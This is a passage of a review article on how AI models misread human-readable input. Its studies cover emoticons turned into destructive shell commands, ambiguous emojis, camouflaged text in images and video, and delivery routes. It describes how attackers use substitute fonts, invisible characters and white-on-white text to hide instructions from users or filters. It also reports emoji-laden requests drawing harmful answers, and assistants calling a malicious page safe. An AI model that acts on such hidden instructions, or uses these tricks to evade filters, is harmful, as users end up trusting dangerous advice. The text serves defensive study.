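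Some of the more detailed findings also need care. The researchers call file deletion the most error-prone scenario, with 14.8% to 18.6% of all confused answers, and single messages more error-prone than longer conversations, with 43.2% to 49.1%. A scenario with more test cases would have a larger share even if models handled it as well as any other, so these figures don't show that models are worst at the most dangerous tasks.

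The researchers also tested whether the error persists when the model runs inside an agent. They took 105 requests that had already confused GPT-4.1-mini and gave them to agents built on the same model with two popular software kits, LangChain and CAMEL. The LangChain agent went wrong on 80 of them (76.2%) and the CAMEL agent on 71 (67.6%). In one case the CAMEL agent added an explanation of why its mistaken command was necessary. Because the researchers chose requests that had already failed, the percentages show that the error often persists but can't be used to estimate how often agents make it overall. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so GPT-4.1-mini on its own might have got some of the 105 right on a second try.

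The study establishes that models from six developers sometimes treat a tone marker as code, and that the result can be a valid command with destructive effects. The correct answers were usually simple, and the models could surely have written them if the user had left the emoticon out, but the study doesn't compare answers with and without it.

### When an emoji has two meanings

Emojis are harder than emoticons to mistake for operators in code, but they can have more than one meaning in ordinary conversation. *EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2025) contains 1,000 test items, each with an ambiguous sentence, a question about the emoji, and two short contexts that point to different answers. In one item, a woman posts a bomb emoji after an announcement. One context describes surprising news, and the other describes a discussion of military action.

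A model that always chose the more popular meaning could get half of the individual answers right without using the context. Huang and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model got both answers in a pair right.

| | Single answers right | Both answers right | Both right, where social intent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4 | 75.2% | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 68.2% | 48.0% | 28.5% |
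| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.5% | 36.7% | 27.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | 38.2% | 13.5% | 11.9% |

The last column covers items in which the reader has to judge, for example, whether a gesture is sincere or dismissive. People did no worse on these than on the other items, but the models in the table did worse, and Gemini 2.5 did much worse.

Many errors came from a fixed preference for one meaning. In 34 test questions about the red lantern emoji, the literal meaning was correct in half and the figurative meaning in the other half. LLaMA-7B chose the figurative meaning 32 times, and GPT-4 chose it 19 times. The sample is small, but the pattern resembles the earlier cases in which a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle after someone changed a number in it.

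One set of figures in the study is inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave different answers to the two contexts in only 40.6% of pairs. Getting both answers right requires giving two different ones, so the figure should be at least 58.8% if it comes from the same pairs. Gemini 2.5's figures have the same problem. The comparison with people is more reliable. GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own, but human graders agreed with it on more than 90% of a sample. The models are now old, though, and a newer one might close much of the gap.

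### Do people read emojis easily?

People got 11.5% of the pairs in *EMODIS* wrong, even though the contexts were written to make the meaning clear. Other studies found far more disagreement, especially over faces. Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2016), in *"Blissfully happy" or "ready to fight"*, asked 304 people in the United States to rate popular emojis from −5 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). The analysis covered 22 emojis of faces and people, each as drawn on five phone platforms. When two people rated the same picture, they disagreed 25% of the time on whether it was positive, neutral or negative. They disagreed most about Microsoft's smiling face with tightly closed eyes, which 54% rated positive and 44% negative.

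Companies draw the same emoji differently, which adds to the confusion. The "grinning face with smiling eyes" has a single code point, but participants described Google's picture as "blissfully happy" and Apple's picture at the time as "ready to fight". A sender and a recipient with different phones could therefore see different expressions, while a language model that processed their messages as text would receive the same code point from both.

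Surrounding words don't reliably help people agree on what an emoji means. *Understanding Emoji Ambiguity in Context* (Miller, Kluver and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 2,482 people and the ten emojis that had caused the most disagreement. Some participants rated an emoji by itself, and others rated it in a real tweet. Disagreement was measured as the average distance between two people's ratings of the same picture. For a person raising both hands, it fell from 2.24 points without text to 1.76 with text. For the relieved face, it rose from 1.63 to 1.94, and for the other eight the change was too small to be statistically reliable. By comparison, ratings of a red heart differed by about 0.7 points, with or without text.

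These results seem to conflict with the high human scores in *EMODIS* because the two studies asked different things. Huang and colleagues wrote contexts for their test and asked what the emoji referred to. The tweets were short, had no conversation around them, and came from strangers who hadn't tried to be unambiguous. Participants also had to judge feelings, and several said they couldn't tell whether a tweet was sarcastic. People may well agree that a peach emoji means the fruit in a message about shopping and still disagree about how happy a smiling emoji is.

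The correct reading is the one the writer intended, and readers as a group can get it wrong. *Sentiment Perception of Readers and Writers in Emoji use* (2017) compared how happy people were when they used an emoji with how positive readers found it. For the crying face and the "disappointed but relieved" face, the writers' average was negative and the readers' was positive. This comparison is rough, because a writer's mood is not quite the same as an emoji's meaning.

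Conventions also differ between groups. *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm* (2026) asked 29 people which emojis were safe to use on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. Thirteen advised against the plain smile unless the sender was very sure of the intention, but 27 thought the facepalm would cause no misunderstanding. A model that treats every smile as friendly would misread some of these users, as would many people from elsewhere.

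Simple emoticons may be easier to interpret. Miller and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which 226 students largely agreed on the feelings behind :-), :-( and ;-). That result isn't evidence about the more elaborate emoticons in the tests with code, but readers of those only have to see that the symbols are decoration. For example, someone who can't tell whether a `~` is playful or affectionate can still know that it doesn't refer to a folder.

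### Disagreement with people is not always an error

If people disagree about an emoji, a model that disagrees with one of them hasn't necessarily misread it. It makes sense to compare how much the model disagrees with people to how much people disagree with each other. *EmoStance* (2026) had three people choose emojis from a list of 136 to fit 120 English utterances, and compared their choices with those of four language models. People and models often differed on the exact emoji, but the three people also differed among themselves. The gap between people and models shrank when the researchers grouped emojis by the broad feeling they express.

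Zheng, Lyu and Luo (2025), in *Irony in Emojis*, found that GPT-4o generally rated emojis as more likely to express irony than people did. It still tended to give higher ratings to the emojis that people rated higher. GPT-4o gave a high irony rating to one emoji that people often use in playful, positive posts, explaining that it could also convey mockery. Overestimating irony in this way could lead a model to misread a sincere message as sarcastic.

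With whole messages, a newer model did about as well as people. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026), GPT-5 labelled financial posts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish by whether the writer expected the market to rise or fall. Its agreement with the majority vote of three human annotators was 0.80, while agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.67 to 0.71. This doesn't show that GPT-5 was better than the annotators, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than one person. The posts also contained words that could reveal the answer without the emojis.

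Research on ordinary text suggests that much of the remaining disagreement between models and people arises because the texts are unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 models on texts that people had already labelled. Average agreement between a model and a person was about 0.89 on texts that people found clear and 0.66 on texts that divided them. The models also disagreed more with each other on the divisive texts. If the same is true of emojis, a study that counts every difference from a human label as a model error will overstate how often models misread emojis, especially the ones that people find hard.

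The case for a distinct weakness in models is stronger when people clearly agree on what an input means. They probably agree about the friendly `~` in the request to delete a directory, although nobody has measured this. They don't clearly agree about many face emojis, so by the strict standard those emojis aren't human-readable inputs.

### Requests that a model understands but treats too lightly

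Software that looks for abusive or dangerous text also has to handle emojis. *Hatemoji* (Kirk et al., 2021) introduced an early test of this called HatemojiCheck, which contains 3,930 short English texts whose correct label is either "hateful" or "not hateful". Three trained annotators labelled every text, and the researchers replaced those that caused repeated disagreement. Because the test was designed around human agreement, a wrong answer from the software is easier to interpret than a disagreement over what a smiling emoji means.

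*Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) later used the same collection to test a language model. It describes seven kinds of test, covering more than one of the failures discussed here. In some texts, an emoji replaces a verb, so the software has to interpret the emoji. In others, emojis replace letters or parts of words, which also changes the tokens.

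HatemojiCheck includes the kind of comparison that the emoticon study lacks. Of its 3,930 texts, 1,804 are altered copies of the others. Some copies remove the emoji or replace it with words, so if software catches the version in words but misses the one with the emoji, the emoji is the likely cause. Others make a hostile statement friendly or aim it at something that isn't a protected group. These copies show whether software recognises hate or only reacts to certain emojis.

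Language models now do some of the checking for harmful content, and emojis can make them worse at it, according to work by Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025) that Cui and colleagues cite. Cui and colleagues also found that seven models gave harmful answers more often when a request contained emojis than when it expressed the same thing in words, even though some of these models could usually identify the intent.

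In the test with 100 requests, GPT-4o identified the intent 87% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 81%, Qwen2.5-7B 65% and Llama 3 41%. The models that recognised the intent more often also gave harmful answers more often. This fits the idea that a model has to understand a request before it can give a harmful answer to it, and would be odd if misunderstanding were the main cause. However, four models are too few to prove the point, and the more capable ones may give more harmful answers simply because they write fuller ones.

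The comparison also has weaknesses. In the recognition test, the researchers told the models to look for harmful intent, and a model that finds it under those instructions may still overlook it when its task is to answer the request. The researchers measured harmful answers on a different set of requests, so we can't check whether a model answered the same requests whose intent it had recognised. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have improved their safety training since. Misunderstanding may still be a large part of the explanation for Llama 3, which missed the intent in more than half of the requests.

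## Can models that take images read what people can read?

Vision-language models can take pictures of text, which include the letter shapes that typed text leaves out. The best of these models can read almost any ordinary print that people can, but even the newest fail to read some kinds of lettering that people find easy.

### The same question as text and as a picture

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, giving each question once as typed text and once as a picture of the same text. A thousand of the questions were about an accompanying image, and the other 500 tested general knowledge. The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the models.

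| Model | Typed text | Picture of the text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9% | 58.2% | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | 11.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | 0.3 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5% | 28.5% | 31.0 |

Larger models again did not reliably lose less. MiMo, with 7 billion parameters, lost almost nothing, while InternVL3.5, with 241 billion, lost nearly 14 points. Losses also depended on the size and style of the lettering. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking lost 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 when the print was very small and 9.2 when the font imitated brush handwriting. With large, plain letters it lost almost nothing, and in some settings it scored slightly higher from the picture than from text.

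To find out how much of the loss came from misreading, Liu and colleagues used separate text-recognition software to turn the pictures back into typed text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% on the original text, 52.3% on the pictures and 56.0% on the best software's transcriptions, so a good transcription recovered about half of the loss. Because the model received typed text in this condition, the remaining 3.1-point loss probably comes from errors in the transcriptions, for example in formulas. Liu and colleagues instead take it as a sign that models handle pictured language differently from typed language.

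Models sometimes do better with an image than with plain text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a comparison of seven models, reports higher scores from images than from plain text on one set of real documents. In a small test in *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026), a Claude model without extended thinking got every answer right when the facts were in a legible image, and 82.5% right when the same facts were in text. Its mistakes with text were small arithmetic errors. The image may have helped by leading it to write the numbers out before adding them.

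### Spliced characters and overlaid words

The results are very different when the letters have an unusual form. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut each character in two and joined parts of different characters into new shapes. They also printed the two halves of 100 eight-letter English words on top of each other in different colours. For "hardware", a red "hard" overlaps a green "ware".

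The paper reports that ten native readers of the scripts read these images with 100% accuracy. None of the nine models got more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly right. GPT-5 did best on the English words, with 20%.

Extra information in the prompt helped little and sometimes hurt. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 that the picture showed an idiom, the average similarity between its answers and the correct ones fell from 15.5% to 1.8%, perhaps because it started guessing familiar idioms. The longer English prompt wrongly described the two halves as "diagonally fused", when they lay on top of each other. Models still did better with it, presumably because it also included an instruction to look for a single eight-letter word.

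The perfect human score is surprisingly high, because the volunteers in Eger and colleagues' study made mistakes even with unaltered sentences, though single words are much easier to copy. Zhang and colleagues call their readers' performance "near-perfect" in places. The idioms also test more than eyesight, because someone who knows the phrase can recognise a few parts and work out the rest. Still, these doubts can't explain a gap between 5% and nearly 100%.

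Some English words were much harder for the models than others. Across all models and prompts, they read "keyboard" correctly in 55.6% of attempts and "hardware" in none, while the people noticed no such difference. The researchers think the hardest words are those whose strokes overlap most.

### Two texts in one picture

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, with models from 2026 and a cleaner design. It used 300 images in a font that draws two letters in each position, one as a thin, sharp outline and the other as soft shading. In the example that gives the paper its title, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". The two texts in each image had the same number of words and letters, about 17 characters on average.

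Ten people typed out what they could read, two to an image. Six models transcribed the same images, first with a plain request to transcribe all the text and then with detailed guidance. The guidance said that there were two texts, described how each was drawn, and told the model to read the second as if the image were blurred. Each image came in two sizes, 512 × 512 and 64 × 64 pixels. An answer counted as correct only if the whole text matched, ignoring capitals and spacing. The figures for the models are from the test with guidance.

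| Reader | Outline, large image | Shading, large image | Shading, small image |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7% | 1.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3% | 0.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 0.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

People read both texts completely in 96.0% of the large images. Without guidance, no model read the shading in any of them, and the models' scores on the outlines ranged from 80.3% to 98.7%. In the small images, neither people nor models could read the outlines at all. The models' scores on the shading ranged from 93.7% to 100% across both prompts, about the same as people's.

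The guidance led some models to report a second text that they still couldn't read. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from reporting an average of 1.09 texts per large image to 1.99, but it never read the shaded text correctly. Sometimes a model found a few of the shaded letters and filled in the rest with likely ones. More often, its second text had nothing to do with the image. Such an answer is a silent failure, and the prompt caused it by telling the model to expect two texts.

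### Why a smaller picture is easier

The outline and the shading differ in spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness changes across a picture. Stripes that repeat every four pixels have a frequency of 1/4 cycle per pixel. Thin, sharp lines need high frequencies, while soft shading consists mostly of low ones.

The finest pattern that pixels can show alternates between dark and light, so it repeats every two pixels and has a frequency of 1/2. If software shrinks a picture by a factor of k, the highest frequency of the original that can survive is

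f = 1/(2k).

Shrinking an image from 512 to 64 pixels per side (k = 8) leaves only patterns that repeat every 16 pixels or more. A simple resizing program averages each block of 8 × 8 pixels into one new pixel. A black line one pixel wide that crosses a white block fills 8 of its 64 pixels, so the new pixel is only one eighth darker than white. A shaded area 40 pixels wide becomes five pixels wide and keeps its darkness. People can get a similar effect by stepping back or squinting, which blurs the fine lines first.

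The researchers made the small images from the large ones, so the large images already contained all the information the models needed. The models can evidently recognize shaded letters, but they failed to use the shading when the sharp outline was also there.

Shrinking an image also makes the letters smaller and usually reduces the number of patches a model has to process. İncidelen and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the two layers separately, so we can't know from their results whether a full-size image with the outlines removed would have been just as easy to read. They also used only one font and only English.

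### Text hidden in photographs

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, tested stronger models on 1,076 images that people had posted online, mostly profile photos, collected from a system that checks online content. Each image had writing worked into its broad pattern of light and dark, which a person can read directly or by squinting. Six people transcribed all the images and scored 98.6, on a scale where 100 is a perfect transcription and a partly correct answer earns some credit.

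The models received the original image, a copy at one eighth of its width and height, or a copy of 40 × 40 pixels.

| Model | Original | One eighth | 40 × 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

Two of the strongest current models still have this weakness. Shrinking the picture helped the Qwen models a lot and Gemini somewhat, but it didn't help GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores of other GPT and Claude models on small images of shaded letters. But photographs are messier than a font, and nearly all of these mixed Chinese characters with Latin letters. The mix of languages explains at most part of the low scores, because GPT-6 Astra scored only 20.9 on the Latin letters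 alone, and Claude Opus 5 scored 33.5.

The scores also don't measure how often these models miss hidden writing in general. Peng and colleagues were looking for real failures, and they had noticed the problem because a model that reviewed such images kept reporting that they contained no text. Because the collection began with failures, any similar model will score badly on it.

Their work helps separate the effects that İncidelen and colleagues could not. When they blurred the images but kept them at full size, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 26.4 to 39.3, although it still processed the same number of vectors. When they cut the number of vectors to 64 without extra blurring, it scored 29.2, and adding strong blurring raised the score to 67.0. Increasing the contrast had no effect. Fine detail is therefore a large part of the problem. The number of vectors may matter too, but the researchers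 couldn't reduce it without also removing some detail.

### When a model corrects what it sees

Models can also misread sharp print if it contains unexpected wording. For example, a model makes an error if it transcribes the misspelling "hosue" as "house". Gemini made a similar mistake with the 8-gallon jug.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared how five vision-language models and two character-recognition programs of an older type read Ancient Greek and Arabic. The older programs have much less freedom to write text that isn't on the page. On scans of real books, overall error rates didn't separate the two types. The best older program and the best model both got 4.1% of the Greek characters wrong on a typical page. But only the models sometimes got stuck repeating themselves or put Latin letters into Arabic lines.

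The researchers then printed text with scrambled letters and asked the models and the older programs to copy it exactly. Scrambling raised the models' typical error rate by 13 to 42 percentage points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic. The older programs' rate rose by 3 to 6 points in both languages. Changing the order of whole words had little effect on either type, so the added errors come mainly from scrambling letters within words.

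The models may have been repairing the text, or they may just be bad at unfamiliar sequences of letters. Karamolegkou and colleagues raise the second possibility and tried to settle the question for Greek by comparing how likely each piece of a model's answer was with and without the image. If a wrong word is about as likely without the image, the model probably got it from its knowledge of the language. olmOCR-2-7B relied less on the image when it substituted a whole word than when it confused two similar letters, while Qwen3-VL-8B relied on it more. So guessing seems to explain some models' errors better than others'.

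No people took this test. Someone who knows the Greek alphabet could presumably copy scrambled letters one at a time, but would be slower and might also "correct" a few. Even so, the comparison with the older programs shows that the scrambled letters were still legible.

### Words that only motion reveals

Unlike the earlier examples, the videos in *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) have no text in any single frame. Every frame looks like random black and white dots. The dots inside the letters move one way and the dots around them move the other way, so the word appears while the video plays and vanishes when someone pauses it. Of the 451 videos, 210 show words and the others show objects or moving scenes.

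Six people identified 98.9% of the words and 98% of all the videos. Every model, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. Models often receive only a few frames of a video, which would make the task impossible, so the researchers varied the number of frames per second. Three people tested on 120 of the videos were 95.6% accurate at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and 0% at 1. Four models scored 0% at every rate.

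Ordinary software can detect the movement. When the researchers used a standard method to find the edges between the two directions of motion and drew them onto the frames as lines, GPT-4o identified 56% of the words and Qwen2-VL-7B 51%.

This is the clearest case in which people use information that the models don't seem to extract at all. However, the models tested are now old, and the videos are unlike anything people normally read.

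### Is the failure architectural?

Several of these studies attribute the misreadings to the models' architecture, the design that developers choose before training, such as how the model divides an image into patches and how its layers connect. Training then adjusts the parameters within that design. If training is at fault, suitable examples might be enough to solve the problem, but if the architecture is at fault, no amount of training will solve it and developers will need a different kind of model.

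Zhang and colleagues call the problem an architectural blind spot because models of different sizes from different developers all failed. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested eleven models on 112 computer-generated images with words or objects hidden in the scenery. The models recognised at most 5.4% of them, even when asked to zoom or adjust the contrast, but recognised 91% to 100% when the images were shrunk to between 32 and 128 pixels. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that vision-language models have a "critical architectural flaw" and put abstract reasoning before basic vision.

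But models can also share a failure because their training data all lacked the same thing. Few ordinary pictures contain spliced characters or words made of shading, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train any model on such images before they drew their conclusion. The models' success with shrunken copies is also evidence against a strict architectural limit, since the architecture was the same for both sizes.

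The best evidence comes from a training experiment by Peng and colleagues, who made two copies of Qwen3.5-9B. The teacher copy received the original image, a shrunken version and the correct transcription, while the student copy received only the original image. At each step of the student's writing, the software compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to possible next pieces of text, and adjusted the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The training set had 5,905 examples, including 3,489 artificial images made for the purpose.

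After training, the student scored 88.6 on the photographs at their original size, up from 26.5, with no change to its architecture. Its scores on three general tests fell slightly. Peng and colleagues also trained one part of the model at a time. Training only the part that processes images raised the score to 71.1, while training only the language part raised it to 29.3, so the problem was mainly in how the model processed images.

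The study also ran simple classifiers on the internal vectors of the model's image part, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before training, a classifier could detect whether an image contained hidden text with a score of up to 0.98, although the model itself often reported none. Telling ten Chinese characters apart was much harder, with a best score of 0.72 before training and 0.98 after. So the original model's vectors carried some information that text was present, but did not clearly record what it said.

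The trained model did no better than the original one on artificial images where the hiding process had destroyed most of the strokes. This limit comes from the images themselves, and people would presumably struggle to read them too.

Peng and colleagues also retested the 56 images from *SemVink* that contain hidden text. On the shrunken copies, four leading models and the untrained Qwen got between 9% and 34%, far below the 91% to 100% that Li and colleagues reported for text. One possible reason is that the two teams used different models and sizes. Another is that Li and colleagues planned to follow a failed answer with a leading question that contained the hidden word, and their high scores may include some answers to it. In Peng and colleagues' test, two human readers who were free to squint recovered only 35.7% of the texts on average. By the strict standard, these images are therefore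 not human-readable, and failures on them are weak evidence of a gap between people and models.

The claim is stronger for the videos. Upadhyay and colleagues trained two models on 400 of their videos, and both still scored zero. They argue that current models analyse each frame first and combine the results later, by which time the motion is lost. If they are right, the fault is in the models' design. However, 400 videos is very few for learning a new kind of vision, and it would be easy to generate thousands more. The experiment doesn't show whether training on that many would help.

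The claim that the architecture makes reading impossible looks wrong for still images, at least when the text is hidden in light and dark. This hasn't been tested for the spliced idioms or overlaid words. But Zhang and colleagues seem right that general progress won't solve the problem by itself. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than the models they tested, and it still missed nearly all of the hidden text in the photographs.

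### Would image tools help?

The human readers had an advantage over the models. They could look at İncidelen and colleagues' images for as long as they liked and from any distance, so they could lean back, squint and look again. Each model received one copy of an image at a time, at a size the researchers had chosen. A fairer comparison would let the model crop, blur or resize the image itself, as an agent that can run code can.

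Tools might make some of these tasks easy. For example, software that separated the red letters from the green ones would undo most of the overlap in the English words. It is harder to predict which tool would reveal writing hidden in a photograph. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) reports that simple changes to a generated picture can reveal symbols hidden in it, but that no single filter is best for every picture. A model would have to try several filters, and it may not try any if it found no text when it first processed the photo.

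*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of such tools. Its 85 problems involve counting, tracing and matching things in realistic pictures, such as following one rope through a tangle, and they are easy for people who look carefully. Three people averaged 96.1%. Without tools, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Agents that could write and run their own image-processing code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. Code helped most on problems that a program could solve reliably, but the agents often failed to detect when their code had gone wrong.

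These problems don't involve hidden writing, so the figures can't be applied to it. Shrinking a picture is also much simpler than writing a program to trace a rope. But on the photographs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did no better when the researchers shrank the images for them. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a leading model could work on such images with its own tools, so for now, comparing the human and model scores means comparing people who could look again with models that mostly could not.

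## How could such inputs reach a system in use?

In most experiments so far, researchers gave the altered input directly to a model. Outside the laboratory, someone has to put it where a system will pick it up, such as on a web page, in an email or in front of a camera. The evidence on these routes comes from laboratory tests, demonstrations and real use. A laboratory test measures how often models fail on inputs that researchers prepared. A demonstration shows that a product people use failed at least once. Evidence of real use shows that someone outside research tried the method for their own purposes, but not necessarily that it worked.

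| Route | What the person sees | What the model receives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page with a special font | Readable text | Meaningless characters or different words | A demonstration, and free tools for publishers |
| Email with invisible characters inside words | Ordinary words | Words in pieces | Real use on a large scale |
| Page or document with hidden text | Nothing | Text, sometimes with instructions | Real use |
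| Written label near an object | An object with a note beside it | An image in which the word competes with the object | Laboratory tests on real photographs, and a simulation |
| Sign in view of a robot or vehicle | A sign that is out of place | Words that may count as an order | Laboratory tests, some with a real robotic vehicle |

### A web page that differs from its code

When someone asks an AI assistant about a web page, the assistant often fetches the page's code and processes the text in it, without drawing the page as a browser would. That text usually matches the words a person sees on screen, but the two can differ because a page can supply its own font, and a font can draw any character as any shape.

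The browser security company LayerX demonstrated the problem in its report *Poisoned Typeface* (2026). Its researchers built a page that looked like a fan site for the video game *Bioshock*. A large green message encouraged visitors to follow some steps to find a hidden extra, but those steps would have given an outsider control of the visitor's computer. In the page's code, the message was a string of meaningless characters, which the font displayed as readable English. The code also contained harmless fan fiction that the page hid from visitors.

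In December 2025 the researchers asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, whether the page was safe. None detected the message, even when the researchers used prompts designed to make them look for it. The assistants answered that the page posed no security concern, and they often encouraged the user to follow the steps.

The hidden fan fiction probably made the error worse, because it gave the assistants something harmless to base their answer on. Given only the meaningless characters, they might have been more cautious.

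LayerX's test is too narrow to support its claim that a simple font can compromise every AI system on the market. By LayerX's own description, all eleven assistants processed the page's code without fully rendering it. An assistant that worked from a screenshot would have received the green message in plain English. The failure therefore depends mainly on which version of the page a product passes to its model, and a more capable model would not necessarily do better. Such a model might decode the text if it suspected a cipher, since people solve letter-substitution puzzles without a key, but none of the assistants got that far.

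LayerX also reports no test in which the same steps appeared in an ordinary font, so we don't know how many of the assistants would have objected to them in that case. It doesn't say how often it asked each assistant, and it reports no victims.

### How the vendors replied

LayerX reported the problem to seven vendors in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of the Dia browser replied that it fell outside the scope of their programmes for reporting security flaws. Perplexity called it a known limitation of language models and compared the user to someone who follows bad advice on any website. Google first gave the report a high priority, then closed it in January 2026 because the scenario relied too much on social engineering (tricking a person into taking the harmful step). Microsoft accepted the report. LayerX says only Microsoft has fully addressed the issue, but does not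 say what Microsoft changed.

These replies are reasonable as decisions about what a reporting programme covers, since the browser worked as designed and nothing would happen until the user ran a command. But Perplexity's comparison leaves out that most people who follow bad advice from a website haven't asked a second source and been told the advice is safe. The user in this scenario did check, as a careful person might, and the answer increased the danger.

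LayerX has a commercial interest in showing that AI assistants overlook threats in the browser. Readers don't have to trust the company to accept its technical point, which follows from how fonts work. Its suggestion that Google closed the case to avoid the effort of a fix is a guess. No vendor other than Microsoft seems to have announced a fix later, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test. The assistants may have changed a lot since then.

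### Publishers who want machines to misread

Some website owners openly use the same gap to keep AI companies from collecting their writing. Hackaday's *ShieldFont* (2026) describes a tool that replaces about a quarter of the words in a page's code, leaving text that is grammatical but makes no sense, while the font displays the original words to visitors. This could cause a less obvious failure than the meaningless characters in LayerX's page, because a model might summarise the altered sentences fluently and its user would have no reason to doubt the summary.

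In December 2026 RMIT, an Australian university, was offering a similar tool called Sans AI. Foley (2026), in *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots*, explains that the text looks like the typeface Courier but becomes nonsense when a program collects it. MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, examined the output and found that the version for social media stores each word backwards, with control characters that make it display correctly, and swaps in Cyrillic lookalikes. It contains no font. MacWright thinks these well-known tricks will probably confuse collecting programs only mildly. The version for web pages replaces the letters with code points that have no fixed meaning in Unicode and that only the supplied font can draw as letters.

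Neither article tests how a language model reads such text. The social media version still contains recognisable letters in reverse order, so a strong model could well recover much of it, but the web version contains far less usable information.

Both tools also affect people. A screen reader, the software that reads pages aloud to blind users, works from the stored text, so it would pronounce the wrong words or none. A commenter on Hackaday's article objected that people who replace a site's font with their own, for example because of dyslexia, would see the altered words with no explanation. Like the model, anyone whose software doesn't draw the page with the right font can't read the intended text.

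Another free font, Mixfont's *Decoy Font*, works in pictures. It puts two letters in each position, like the lettering that İncidelen and colleagues tested. Mixfont claims that AI models follow the thin outlines even when the text is small, but the models in that earlier test read the shaded letters almost perfectly in small images. So whether someone's message stays private may depend on how large the picture is when a product processes it.

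### Invisible characters in phishing emails

The best evidence of real use comes from *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Microsoft, 2026), which describes a wave of fraudulent emails offering business loans and credit lines. The senders had placed an invisible character inside telltale words such as "funding". The recipient saw the ordinary word, but the email filter received "fun" and "ding" with the invisible character between them.

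Microsoft researchers found the emails while searching for a different kind of message, one that hides instructions to AI assistants in a little-used group of invisible characters. The first version of the search also flagged harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, because Unicode builds those flags from the same characters. After the researchers excluded the flags, most of the remaining hits came from security companies and people testing the technique.

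On Sunday 8 February 2026, the search flagged about 21,000 messages. The next day it flagged more than 1.3 million. The count had been low all week, so the senders' usual drop in activity at weekends doesn't explain the jump. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. Heavy use lasted about three months and fell sharply after 15 May. Roughly 96% of the flagged volume came from senders with finance-themed names.

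In the sample that Microsoft examined, the senders used the characters only to break up words, much as the # broke up "re#ad" in the earlier example. None of the messages contained hidden instructions. The words looked the same on the recipient's screen, so people could almost certainly read them.

It is less clear whether the trick worked. Parts of Microsoft's filter that didn't depend on the invisible characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links, flagged over 99% of the messages. Even 1% of a million messages is 10,000, but Microsoft doesn't say how many reached an inbox, or whether the filter would have caught those messages if they hadn't contained the characters. Its explanation of how the characters could disrupt a machine-learning filter is plausible, but the report includes no test of it. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service used to send most of the emails,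 told Microsoft that its own checks reached the same verdicts with and without the characters.

The wider campaign began before the senders adopted the characters and continued after they dropped them, so they evidently didn't need the trick, though they may have given it up because filters had begun to treat it as a warning sign. The episode shows that criminals considered the method practical enough to use on millions of messages, but not how much they gained from it.

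### Text meant only for the model

Microsoft originally searched for the reverse case, hidden instructions that an assistant might act on, depending on its safeguards and permissions. Such instructions can be hidden without invisible characters. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that people used white text on a white background to influence search engines 25 years ago, and that the technique has now turned up in a US court filing. Someone could hide text the same way in a résumé that software will screen, or in a research paper that a reviewer might give to an assistant.

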